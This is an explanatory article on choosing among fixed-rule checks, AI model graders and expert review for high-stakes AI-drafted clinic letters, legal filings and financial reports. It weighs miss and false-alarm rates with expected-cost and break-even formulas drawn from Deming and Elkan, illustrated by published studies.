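# Choosing between exact checks, model graders and expert review when a missed failure is costly

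## Graders and the two errors they make

Organisations in medicine, law and finance use AI systems to draft letters, filings and reports. Before anyone relies on a draft, a grader has to decide whether it is acceptable. The grader may be a fixed rule in code, a second AI model that reads the draft, or a qualified person. Graders make two kinds of error. They pass some drafts that nobody should use, and they flag some that are fine. In high-stakes work the first error can do far more harm than the second, so it matters how often each kind of grader passes a bad draft.

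Suppose an AI scribe, a product that listens to a consultation and drafts the record of it, writes a hospital clinic's letter to a patient's family doctor. The letter reads well and covers the complaint, the findings and the plan, but it omits the penicillin allergy the patient mentioned. According to NICE's *Drug Allergy* (2014), a guideline for the British health service, a later prescriber may take missing allergy information to mean no allergy. Between 2005 and 2013, staff reported 18,079 incidents involving drug allergy to the national reporting system, including six deaths. Complete letters would not have prevented all of these, since most of the patients had a known allergy that was usually on file somewhere.

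Real scribes make this error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and checked the resulting 565 notes for errors. Missing or wrong allergy and medication details were the largest group, with 111 of 618 verified findings. One note recorded a prescription but no allergy status, although the doctor had asked about allergies and the patient had answered. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer was inaudible, but the note listed a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin from someone with a suspected heart attack. The scribes had no access to patient records, and scribes linked to hospital records might avoid some of these errors.

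A rule in code needs a fixed place to check for the missing penicillin allergy, and British outpatient letters have one. The Professional Record Standards Body's *Outpatient Letter Standard* makes the section on allergies and adverse reactions mandatory, and NHS Digital's specification for the electronic version requires exactly one such section, in coded form. A few lines of code can therefore reject a letter whose allergy section is absent or blank. A letter that wrongly says "none known" would still pass unless the code also compared the section with the allergy list in the patient's record. Even that comparison would miss the allergy if the patient first mentioned it that morning, because the list would have no entry for it.

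A model grader needs the transcript as well as the letter, because an omission leaves no faulty sentence to point at. Even with the transcript, model graders are weak at catching omissions. A doctor needs time to check the letter, and either the transcript or a good memory of the conversation. Memory may not be enough, because Medical Economics (2026) mentions anecdotal reports of clinicians who do not recognise their own notes.

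### The three kinds of grader

An exact check is a fixed rule, such as a lookup, a sum or a range test, that gives the same verdict on the same input. A model grader, often called an LLM (large language model) judge, is an AI model prompted to judge another model's output. In expert review, a qualified person, such as a clinician, lawyer or analyst, reads the output and decides.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from the AI developer Anthropic, gives the usual account of graders written in code. They are fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug, but they are also brittle, meaning they reject valid answers that do not match the expected pattern. Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, at first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, partly because the grader expected "96.124991…" and marked "96.12" as wrong. The score rose to 95% after researchers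 fixed this and other faults and ran the model in a less constrained setup.

Model graders can handle open-ended text and nuance, but their verdicts can change from one run to the next, they cost more than code, and they first need to be calibrated against human graders. Anthropic lists "gold standard quality" as a strength of human graders, and lists their being slow and expensive as weaknesses. "Gold standard" here means that other graders have to match human verdicts; it doesn't measure how often those verdicts are wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which reviewing physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted patient messages.

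Anthropic advises using deterministic graders where possible, models where necessary, and people "judiciously for additional validation". This ranking is sensible for speed and repeatability, but an organisation that fears one error much more than the other also needs to know how often each grader makes that error.

### Two errors in a thousand letters

Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 clinic letters, and 10 of them are failures, meaning that they contain an error serious enough that nobody should send them as they stand. The failure rate, the share of all outputs that are failures before any grading, is 1%. An invented grader then reads all 1,000:

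| | Failures | Acceptable letters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 7 | 99 | 106 |
| Grader passes | 3 | 891 | 894 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of failures that the grader passes, here 3 of 10, or 30%. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable letters that it flags, here 99 of 990, or 10%. In medical terms, with a failure as the thing to detect, this grader has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. The two rates have different denominators, and acceptable letters far outnumber failures, so only about one in fifteen flagged letters is a failure.

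Filling in such a table requires reference labels, which are verdicts, usually from experts, that everyone agrees to treat as true. These labels depend on how strict the experts are, so a buyer can learn very little from a failure rate without knowing the standard used. When Fox and colleagues varied the standard of review on a sample of their scribe notes, the share of notes with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97%.

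A grader's operating point is its miss rate and false-alarm rate at one setting. If a model grader scores letters from 0 to 10 and flags everything below 7, raising the threshold to 8 will flag more failures but also more good letters. Rewording the prompt can have the same effect. Fox and colleagues gave a model 300 clinical texts, 156 of which contained an error that physicians had labelled, under two prompts that differed only in whether they also asked about completeness. The longer prompt cut the miss rate from 12.2% to 3.2% but raised the false-alarm rate from 52.8% to 72.9%. With false alarms held at 10%, the two prompts caught the same share of errors, so the longer prompt had made the grader flag more texts without making it any better at telling good texts from bad.

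Choosing a grader by overall agreement can mean choosing one that catches no failures. A grader that passes every letter agrees with the reference labels on 990 of the 1,000 letters, or 99%, but its miss rate is 100%. The grader in the table catches seven of the ten failures, yet it agrees with the labels on only 898 letters, or 89.8%.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) warns about this problem in safety testing, where failures are usually rare. A common remedy is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that subtracts the agreement two raters would reach by chance. Kappa gives the do-nothing grader a zero, but it gives the useful one only 0.10, which would lead most readers to reject it. Chance-corrected measures tend to fall this low when one class is rare. Balanced accuracy instead averages the share of failures caught with the share of acceptable outputs passed. It gives the first grader 50% and the second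 80%, which ranks them correctly. However, it gives a point of miss rate the same weight as a point of false-alarm rate. Where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, the two rates have to be kept separate and each weighted by the harm its errors cause.

High overall agreement can hide missed failures in real evaluations too. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Human experts had found about 7.5% of the feedback items invalid. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid items but rejected under 25% of the invalid ones, which means a false-alarm rate below 4% and a miss rate above 75%. Jain and colleagues count a valid item as the "positive", so their true negative rate is the share of failures caught. A judge that accepted exactly 96% of the valid items and rejected exactly 25% of the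 invalid ones would agree with the experts on about 91% of items, slightly less than the 92.5% it would reach by accepting everything. The models date from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may miss less, but their misses would be just as hard to see in an overall agreement figure.

A grader can agree with people less often and still miss far fewer failures. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model graded AI answers to questions about statutes and agreed with human raters on 88.3% of them. The raters judged 28% of the answers incorrect. The model wrongly passed 0.9% of all answers, which gives a miss rate of about 3%. Nearly all the disagreements were over answers that the model rejected and the raters accepted, often because the answer was true but underspecified. Its false-alarm rate was about 15%. The model's agreement with people was slightly lower than that of the judges of student feedback,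 but those judges typically passed three in four failures.

Working software can also end up with a grader that passes everything, even though nobody intended it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automated gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few hard-coded conditions. A model grader also read the conversations and noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220, but the gate did not use those notes. A miss rate therefore describes the whole system that decides whether an output goes out, and measuring the model grader alone would have given the company a misleadingly low one.

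### Before release, at the gate and afterwards

Organisations grade outputs at three points, and the same operating point has different consequences at each.

Before release, developers run the system on a set of test cases and look at the total score, so a wrong verdict harms nobody directly. If a grader misses 30% of failures in both the old version and the new one, the better version will usually still score higher. A type of failure that the grader never catches is more serious, because a version full of such failures scores as well as one without them. Test cases also differ from real use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a publication of the US standards institute NIST, that controlled tests cannot account for real-world dynamics and that a model may behave differently when given the same input twice. A good score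 before release is therefore weak evidence about any particular letter.

A gate grades every output before use, so each failure it misses reaches someone. In the table, three defective letters go to family doctors. Each false alarm delays a good letter and takes up a reviewer's time, and the gate flags about 14 good letters for every failure it catches. If false alarms had no other drawbacks, an organisation that is very worried about misses could tighten the gate until it caught nearly everything.

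Experience with drug-allergy alerts suggests that false alarms can cause misses when a person reviews the alerts. At a large hospital in Alabama, an exact check halts a prescription when the drug matches or resembles something on the patient's allergy list. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 such alerts in 2023, and prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. An override does not prove that the alert was false, since people may click through from habit, and Masud and colleagues suspect that many do. Stronger evidence of false alarms is that in 52% of alerts the patient had already received the same drug after the allergy was recorded, and presumably tolerated it. Masud and colleagues also cite research in which large numbers of false alerts led clinicians to overlook the true ones. When this happens,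 the miss rate of the rule alone will understate the misses of the whole process.

An audit grades a sample of outputs after they have been used. It comes too late to stop a faulty letter in the sample, but it can show how often failures get past the gate and what kind they are. In the pilot behind *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe and evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%. Medical Economics reports that they found omissions in 18% of the sample and judged 94.7% of the notes free of significant errors. The physicians were checking notes of their own consultations, so they could draw on memory but were not very independent.

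Both errors distort an audit, and when failures are rare, false alarms may distort it more. If the grader in the table audited all 1,000 letters, it would flag 106, suggesting a failure rate of 10.6%, ten times the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same two error rates in an example. At those rates, the raw score understates a system's accuracy when more than 75% of its outputs are correct and overstates it when fewer are. A judge that accepts everything gives every system a score of 100%. Correcting the score requires estimates of both error rates. Sample size is a separate problem. A 4.7% sample of the 1,000 letters would contain 47 letters and, about six times in ten, none of the ten failures.

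Much published advice on choosing a grader concerns the first of these points, testing before release. An undated page of Anthropic's developer documentation recommends that teams "Prioritize volume over quality" in their test cases, and its advice on human grading is "Avoid if possible". The reason, according to Albert (2024) in *Building evals*, is that a team writes its test questions once but has to grade the answers every time it re-runs the test. This is good advice for people who re-run a test after each change to a prompt, because one missed failure among several hundred cases barely moves the score and they have another chance to find it on the next run.

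The 2026 guide is also about automated tests "run during development without real users". In it, Anthropic notes that systematic studies in law, finance and healthcare need human experts. None of this was advice about gates. When a gate passes the letter that omits the penicillin allergy, the error can't be averaged with other cases, and the next prescriber has only that letter to rely on.

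## How the cost of a missed failure decides how much checking to buy

A grader that misses fewer failures usually costs more to run. Whether it is worth the extra money depends on how common failures are and how much harm each missed failure does. An organisation can combine these quantities in a short formula to compare any two graders whose error rates it knows.

### The expected cost of one output

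Suppose every output goes through the same grader, at a price of c per output. If the failure rate is p, the miss rate is m and each missed failure causes an average loss of L, missed failures add p·m·L to the cost of an average output. If the false-alarm rate is f and each false alarm costs R to deal with, false alarms add (1 − p)·f·R. The expected cost per output is the sum:

C = c + p·m·L + (1 − p)·f·R

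Now compare a cheap grader, number 1, with a dearer one, number 2, that misses fewer failures. Setting their expected costs equal and solving for L gives the loss at which they break even:

L* = [(c₂ − c₁) + (1 − p)(f₂ − f₁)R] ÷ [p(m₁ − m₂)]

The numerator is the extra cost of grader 2 per output, after counting any change in false alarms. The denominator is the number of extra failures it catches per output. L* is the cost of catching one more failure by switching to grader 2, so switching is worthwhile if a missed failure costs more than L*. If grader 2 misses as many failures as grader 1, the denominator is zero, and no loss is large enough to justify the higher price.

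### An invented example

An AI system drafts clinic letters, and 1% of them are failures. A false alarm costs $10, which pays a clerk to look up the one fault the grader named, find that the letter was right, and release it. The clinic can choose one of three graders, or none:

| Grader | Price per letter | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Expected cost if L = $500 | Expected cost if L = $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
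| None | $0 | 100% | 0% | $5.00 | $500 |
| Exact check | $0 | 80% | 0.1% | $4.01 | $400 |
| Model grader | $0.05 | 40% | 5% | $2.55 | $201 |
| Expert | $15 | 30% | 2% | $16.70 | $165 |

If a missed failure costs $500, the model grader is cheapest. Sending every letter unchecked would lose only $5 a letter on average, so an expert reading at $15 would cost more than it saved even if the expert caught every failure. If a missed failure costs $50,000, the expert is cheapest at an average of $165 a letter, although $150 of that is the loss from failures the expert misses.

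The model grader and the expert break even at a loss of about $14,650. Over 1,000 letters the expert costs $14,950 more in fees, saves $297 in false alarms, and catches seven failures where the model catches six. The clinic pays the difference for that one extra failure. (The exact check is the cheapest of the three only if a missed failure costs less than about $134.)

The break-even loss depends heavily on the failure rate, p. If better drafting cuts p to 0.1%, the expert has to read 10,000 letters to catch one more failure than the model does, and the break-even loss rises to about $146,500. The gap between the expert's and the model's miss rates matters just as much. An expert who missed 20% of failures would be worth paying for at any loss above about $7,300, but one who missed 40% would almost never be. These figures are for graders working alone, and using several together changes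 them.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories faced a simpler version of this choice long before AI. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese industry from 1950, gave a rule for whether to inspect the parts that suppliers deliver. *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad*, the Spanish edition of his *Out of the Crisis*, defines k₁ as the cost of inspecting one part and k₂ as the cost of taking apart, repairing and retesting an assembly because a defective part got into it. If the share of defective parts is below k₁/k₂, the factory should inspect no parts, and if it is above k₁/k₂, the factory should inspect every part.

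The rule follows from the formula for C. An inspector who makes no errors costs c per part, and no inspection costs p·L per part, so the two are equal when p = c/L. While the process is stable, inspecting only some of the parts is never cheaper than the better choice between inspecting all of them and inspecting none. If each part has the same independent chance of being defective, finding a bad part in the sample doesn't change the chance that an uninspected part is bad.

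In one of Deming's examples, a television manufacturer tested every integrated circuit it received, at 30 cents each. Only one or two in 10,000 were bad, and replacing a bad one at the end of the line cost $30. Testing would have paid only if at least 1% of the circuits were bad. The firm was wasting 29.6 cents on each circuit, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 of them.

In Deming's bank example, the case for checking every transaction depends on how many errors the checkers find. Checking a transaction costs 25 cents, correcting an error later costs $500, and at least one transaction in 1,000 contains an error. The rule assumes that checkers find every error, which puts the break-even rate at one in 2,000, so it favours checking everything. But Deming adds that checkers of this kind of work may find only half of the errors, or two in three at best. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a checker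 who finds half saves an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × $500, or 25 cents, per transaction, which is exactly what the check costs. Deming's remedy was to have two people do the work separately and a machine compare their results.

The rule also assumes that the factory tests the finished product before shipping it. *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a newsletter article from SPC for Excel, lists this as one of the rule's four assumptions. The test limits the loss because a bad part is sent for repair. An AI-drafted letter gets no such test after it passes the gate.

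The rule also needs a failure rate that stays on one side of the break-even point. Deming called the alternative a "state of chaos", in which quality swings widely and unpredictably. An AI scribe whose vendor changes the underlying model without notice could plausibly be in that state. For such cases Deming passed on a set of rules from Joyce Orsini's doctoral research:

- If k₂ is at least 1,000 times k₁, inspect everything.
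- If it is between 10 and 1,000 times k₁, test a sample of 200 from each lot, and inspect the rest if the sample contains a defective item.
- If it is less than 10 times k₁, inspect nothing.

If an expert charges $15 a reading, full inspection would start when a missed failure costs $15,000. Orsini's rules don't use the failure rate, so they are useful for a new system that nobody has measured yet. But like Deming's rule, they assume that inspection is free of errors. If the expert makes mistakes, the loss would have to be higher to justify the fee.

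Deming thought improving the process was better than inspecting its products, and the invented example supports this view. If each missed failure loses $50,000, halving the clinic's failure rate to 0.5% and keeping the model grader would cut the expected cost from $201 to $101 a letter. Hiring the expert without improving the drafts would only cut it to $165.

### Elkan's threshold for flagging an output

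Deming's inspector can tell whether a part is bad by looking at it, but most graders of text can at best estimate how likely a failure is. Someone has to decide how high that estimate must be before flagging the output. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard answer for any system that sorts cases into two classes.

Let q be the probability that one particular letter is a failure. Passing it costs q·L on average, and flagging it costs (1 − q)·R on average, if correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging is cheaper when q·L is larger than (1 − q)·R, which means when

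q > R ÷ (R + L)

With R at $10 and L at $500, the threshold is about 2%, so the clinic should flag even a letter that is 97% likely to be fine. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs.

At a loss of $50,000 the threshold drops to 0.02%. The average letter has a 1% chance of being a failure, so the rule would flag almost every letter. The formula for C gives an unrealistically low cost in this case. By that formula, a grader that flagged everything would miss nothing and cost $9.90 a letter, compared with $165 for the expert. But the $10 used for R only pays a clerk to look into one named complaint. If every letter is flagged without a named complaint, someone has to read each one in full, which would cost as much as expert review and miss as many failures. R has to cover the work actually done after a flag, and the formula is only right if that work corrects every flagged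 failure.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. The cost table supplied with a widely used German credit dataset assigned 1 to refusing a loan to a good customer, 5 to lending to a bad one, and 0 to refusing a bad one. But a bank that refuses a loan keeps the same money whoever applied, so both refusals must have the same cost. The formula for C has a similar gap, since it includes the cost of flags on good letters but not of flags on bad ones, which also take someone's time. In the example this hardly matters, because adding $10 for each correct flag only raises the break-even loss from $14,653 to $14,663. It would matter more if a quarter of the outputs were failures.

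The loss from a missed failure can vary between outputs. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount, and approving a genuine one earns 2% of it. Refusing a payment gains $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was genuine. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $5,000 payment if it is above about 2%. Similarly, a clinic could set a lower threshold for checking letters about patients who take dangerous drugs, and a law firm could do so for filings that it cannot later amend.

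All this requires accurate probabilities. A grader calibrated on a test set in which half the outputs are failures will give estimates that are far too high for a clinic where 1% are. Elkan derives a correction, which assumes that failures look the same in both places and are only rarer in the clinic. It reduces an estimate of 90% on the test set to about 8% in the clinic. Some classifiers also rank cases well but give probabilities that are too extreme, and for these Elkan recommends finding a threshold by experiment. That is probably best for a model grader that returns a score out of ten, since nothing guarantees that a 7 means a 30% chance of failure.

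### Where the failure rate comes from

An organisation can learn p only from outputs that experts have labelled, and a single figure can leave out a lot. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues show how much in *First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised 2026), a study of medical advice. They took 100 real questions that doctors had sent to specialists at a large academic hospital, and made 1,000 variants by changing case details. A panel of 29 physicians then rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. For each action, they judged whether a doctor should take it and whether getting it wrong could do mild, moderate or severe harm. An error counted as severe only if the raters were unanimous.

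Across 20 general AI models and four clinical tools, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Answering specialist questions is a different task from drafting letters, but if those were the failure rates in the invented example, the break-even loss between the model grader and the expert would be about $5,050 at the lowest rate and $600 at the highest. A clinic that takes its failure rate from a study of another product could easily choose the wrong grader.

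More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a necessary test that the advice left out. The kind of failure matters because a grader may catch one kind far better than another. Suppose that of every ten failures in the clinic's letters, eight are minor and cost $500 each if missed, and two are omissions that cost $50,000 each. The average loss is $10,400. At that figure the formula puts the model grader at about $42 a letter and the expert at $46, so the clinic buys the model. Now suppose that the four failures in ten that the model misses include both of the omissions. Its true expected cost is then about $102 a letter. If the expert misses 30% of each kind, the expert's cost is still $46, and the clinic has made the wrong choice by a wide margin. The remedy is to give each kind of failure its own rate, miss rate and loss, and to add up the products:

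C = c + p₁·m₁·L₁ + p₂·m₂·L₂ + … + (1 − p)·f·R

Here the small numbers stand for kinds of failure, and p is their combined rate.

The failure rate and the loss also have to refer to the same errors. A stricter standard of review can more than triple the failure rate, as it did for Fox and colleagues' scribe notes, but most of the added errors are smaller, so the average loss per error has to fall. An organisation that takes its failure rate from a strict audit and its loss from its worst lawsuit will greatly overstate the value of checking.

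One result of the NOHARM study bears on R. Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing, and found the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than for any of the AI systems. A gate that blocks advice without replacing it may therefore hurt the patient. Where that can happen, the cost of a false alarm includes the harm from the delay and may be far more than $10.

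### Where the loss comes from

The usual way to estimate L is to list what happens after a missed failure and price each part. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, did this for a trucking company whose drivers sometimes signed for ten cartons and brought back nine. It cost about $25 to search the platform or the truck for the missing carton, $15 to send a driver back to the shipper, and $10 to set the other nine aside during the search. If the carton never turned up, the company owed the shipper its value, usually between $10 and $1,000. Deming put the average loss from this and other mistakes by drivers at $50. One terminal's 617 recorded mistakes cost it $31,000 in claims. Deming called that figure a minimum because it left out searches and administration.

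The loss also grows as a mistake passes through more stages of work. Deming says that in office work, correcting an error after several stages may cost 20, 50 or 100 times as much as correcting it at the start.

We can do the same exercise for the clinic letters, again with invented figures. Of every 100 missed failures, the family doctor notices 90, and each costs $50 in phone calls and a corrected letter. Nine lead to $2,000 each of extra care. One ends in a serious injury that costs $1 million. The average loss is $10,225, which is below the break-even figure of $14,650, so the clinic should use the model grader. But if two of the 100 end in a serious injury, the average is about $20,200 and the clinic should pay for the expert. Nearly all of the loss comes from serious injuries, which are the rarest outcome and the one the clinic knows least about.

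### Harms that resist a price

Deming would have distrusted that million-dollar figure. In the 1975 paper, he wrote that "no dollar-value" can be put on a customer's unhappiness and the business it loses, and that cost-benefit analysis has important uses but serious limitations. He suspected that if Japanese manufacturers had relied on it in 1949 to decide whether to learn statistical quality control, they would have voted against it or would still be studying the question. Michel Baudin's *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), a blog post about manufacturing, calls Deming's rule "logically unimpeachable" but notes that the cost of accepting a defective item is hard to assess. Most of that cost is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify, and harm to a patient is even harder to quantify.

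Harms can be weighed without using money. Elkan points out that costs can be wasted time or the severity of an illness. An earlier version of the NOHARM study counted a moderate error as five mild ones and a severe error as 25. Such weights are enough to rank two AI systems by safety, but not to decide whether to pay an expert $15, because the fee is in dollars and the harm is not. Any organisation that buys checking, or decides not to, has compared the two, even if nobody wrote the comparison down.

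The clinic can use the break-even figure without knowing whether a missed failure costs $100,000 or $2 million on average. It only has to decide whether the average loss is above or below $14,650, and if every plausible estimate falls on the same side, the choice of grader is settled. This works well for many outputs. A wrong room number in an appointment letter clearly costs less than $14,650, and an error that would probably put a patient in intensive care clearly costs more.

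The reply fails when plausible estimates of the loss fall on both sides of the break-even point, as they did for the clinic that could not tell whether one or two missed failures in 100 end in serious injury. Uncertainty about the break-even point also weakens the reply. A tenfold error in p moves that point tenfold, and if the expert's miss rate is 35% instead of 30%, the break-even loss doubles to about $29,300. Someone who is confident that the loss exceeds $14,650 may be much less sure that it exceeds $29,300 or $146,500.

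Another limit is that the break-even figure only ranks the available graders. At a loss of $50,000 per missed failure, the expert is the best of the three but still misses three failures in every 1,000 letters. If AI drafting saves the clinic $20 a letter and the remaining errors cost it an average of $150 a letter, the clinic should probably not use AI for these letters, unless its doctors make as many errors when they write the letters themselves. Treating a harm as beyond price doesn't help either, because the formula then picks the grader with the lowest miss rate, however much it costs and however small the improvement. According to Curious Cat's *Deming Management Concepts*, Deming made an exception for extreme situations, such as those where safety is at risk, and accepted that inspecting everything may then be necessary. That seems reasonable, but it leaves open how good the inspection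 has to be.

### When averages mislead

Rare, very large losses are hard to estimate from records, even when everyone agrees on what each one would cost. Suppose the clinic sends 10,000 letters a year through the model grader. The grader will miss about 40 failures a year, and if one in 100 of those leads to a million-dollar injury, the clinic can expect such an injury about once every two and a half years. Roughly two years out of three will have none. Anyone who uses the records from one of those years will estimate the average loss at about $230 and conclude that expert review is not nearly worth its price. Reviewing samples of outputs has the same weakness because, as Wu and colleagues say, it cannot systematically detect the rare but severe failures that matter most for safety.

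A single loss of $1 million also counts the same in an expected cost as 10,000 losses of $100. The two may be roughly equivalent for a large hospital group, but not for a small practice that one uninsured claim would close. Such a practice has good reason to pay for more checking than expected cost alone would justify.

A single software fault can also repeat across thousands of outputs. If an update makes a scribe drop the allergy section from every letter about a follow-up visit, and the grader does not catch that kind of omission, it will miss every one. The expected cost per letter would still be correct if p and m allowed for such episodes, but values measured in a month without one will not. The loss per failure may also change, because correcting one letter takes a phone call, while correcting 5,000 means finding and contacting the patients and perhaps answering to a regulator.

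A fault that repeats is easier to find. Five expert readings of follow-up letters after the update would cost $75. If each reading has a 30% chance of missing the fault, and the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.2%. The chance is higher if the experts tend to overlook the same kind of omission. None of these readings would be worth its $15 if judged only by the $500 loss it might prevent on a single letter. Deming similarly advised factories to look at some incoming parts even where the rule is to inspect nothing, so that they are never without information.

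## Exact checks: what fixed rules can and cannot verify

In an exact check, code extracts a field from the output, compares it with a trusted record or rule, and returns a pass or fail.

Suppose a clinic letter recommends amoxicillin, 500 mg three times a day. The code extracts the drug, dose and frequency, calculates a daily total of 1,500 mg, and compares it with the permitted range in a drug database. It then checks the patient's allergy list for the drug. A search for the word "amoxicillin" would miss an entry for "penicillin", the family amoxicillin belongs to, so hospital software also matches drugs by class. This wider matching produced most of the allergy alerts at the Alabama hospital that Masud and colleagues studied. There, 9.7% of alerts involved the same drug as the recorded allergy, 65.8% involved a drug of the same class, and 24.5% came from a looser grouping of drugs that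 might cause the same reaction.

For a court filing, the code extracts a case name and a citation such as "995 F.2d 348", which means page 348 of volume 995 of a series of published opinions. It looks up the citation in a database such as CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions, and compares the names. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an example in which this citation appeared with the name *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*. The case on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, so the citation fails the check.

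Code can check a total in a financial report by adding up its components. Apple's accounts for 2025 list $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling and administration, so total operating expenses must be $62,151 million. US companies file their accounts in XBRL, a format that attaches a machine-readable tag to each figure, so code can find a figure without reading the prose around it. *AUDITFLOW* (2026) uses three standard rules for such filings, which test whether a figure has the right sign, whether breakdowns add up to the whole, and whether totals follow from the filing's own calculation structure.

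### Errors that no rule covers

A rule catches only the errors it was written to catch. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) took the accounts of 43 large US companies, changed one figure at a time, and ran 15 fixed accounting rules on the 1,942 altered versions. The rules raised no false alarms on the 43 originals, but they caught only 52.8% of the errors. They caught every mismatch between two statements, such as a net income that differs between the income statement and the cash flow statement, because they compared those figures directly. They caught 31% of errors in sums and 14% of inconsistencies between years.

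The size of an error made almost no difference to whether the rules caught it. They caught a deviation of half a percent in a figure they covered but missed a deviation of 20% in a figure that no rule covered. Size mattered only when Panda let the rules ignore small discrepancies. With a tolerance of 5%, the share of errors caught fell to 21.5%.

When more rules were added, for a total of 30, the checker caught every error but also flagged every clean statement. Some of the new rules did not hold for real companies. One required capital expenditure to equal all cash spent on investing, but companies also buy and sell businesses and securities, and on clean data the two figures could differ by more than 1,000%.

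A check can also miss a failure because someone has switched off the relevant rule. Hospitals, for example, buy medication rules from a vendor and then choose which alerts their prescribers see. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, tested one such product with a standard set of fictitious patients and unsafe prescriptions. With every alert switched on, it caught 94% of the unsafe prescriptions. The 358 hospitals that used the product between 2017 and 2019 caught an average of 61% to 69% each year, and in 2018 individual hospitals ranged from 24% to 100%.

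| Type of unsafe prescription | Caught with every alert on | Average across hospitals, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Daily dose too high | 100% | 80.4% |
| Wrong for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Wrong for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Potentially fatal | 100% | 81.2% |

The brand of record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation between hospitals, so Co and colleagues attribute most of the difference to local configuration. The data are several years old, and more recent scores average about 75% across hospitals using any product. Still, a vendor's miss rate for a set of rules is a poor guide to their miss rate once a hospital has installed them.

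### Misread text

Extraction is easy when the output has a fixed field and much harder when the code has to find the fact in prose. A rule that extracts "10 mg" but not the frequency will pass a letter that tells a patient to take methotrexate 10 mg daily. For arthritis, 10 mg is an ordinary weekly dose, and taking it every day can kill. A rule that recognises only milligrams may find no dose in "half a gram", and if the programmer treated "nothing found" as a pass, the letter goes out with its dose unchecked.

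Requiring the AI system to fill in a coded field avoids most of these problems, but the check then covers only that field and won't catch an error if the accompanying text gives a different dose.

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) deals with misreading by adding a third verdict, abstention, to a system that checks AI answers to numerical questions about company filings. A language model reads the question and proposes which figures and which formula the answer needs. Fixed code then takes the figures from the tagged filing, confirms that the formula has a documented source, and tests whether the answer agrees with the figures and formula to within half a unit of the last reported digit. If the code can't find a figure or a documented source for the formula, it abstains.

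In one test, a small open model, Qwen3-30B, answered 600 questions and got 232 wrong. VeriFin accepted none of the wrong answers, while a model grader accepted 87, a miss rate of 37.5%. VeriFin's false-alarm rate was also lower, at about 17% against 55%. Some of its false alarms came from misreadings, such as checking a correct answer about 2025 against figures for 2026, or confusing the net value of a company's property with the gross value. Such misreadings usually cause VeriFin to reject a correct answer, since a wrong answer would have to match the wrong calculation to be accepted.

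These results probably overstate how well the method works, because Hall and colleagues built the 600 questions from the same calculation structures that VeriFin uses to check answers. VeriFin still accepted no wrong answers on two sets of financial questions from other sources, but it abstained much more often. It abstained on 20% of one set and 30% of the other when the answers came from GPT-5.5, a stronger model. A person or another grader would have to decide those cases.

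### Errors in the trusted record

A missing entry in a patient's allergy list lets the prescription through, and an entry for an allergy the patient doesn't have raises a false alarm every time someone prescribes the drug. Nausea and vomiting made up about 31% of the reactions listed in the overridden alerts at the Alabama hospital, and neither usually indicates an allergy. This may be one reason prescribers there overrode even the alerts for an exact drug match 98.7% of the time. Matching drugs more narrowly would have removed most of the alerts without making the remaining ones much more credible.

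Such override rates are common but not inevitable. A systematic review cited by Masud and colleagues found rates from 44% to 97% for allergy alerts. According to *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, studies of hospital prescribing repeatedly find rates above 90%, and prescribers judge most of these overrides appropriate. Alerts based on better evidence seem to be overridden less often. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%) about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. The rate varied by setting, from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology.

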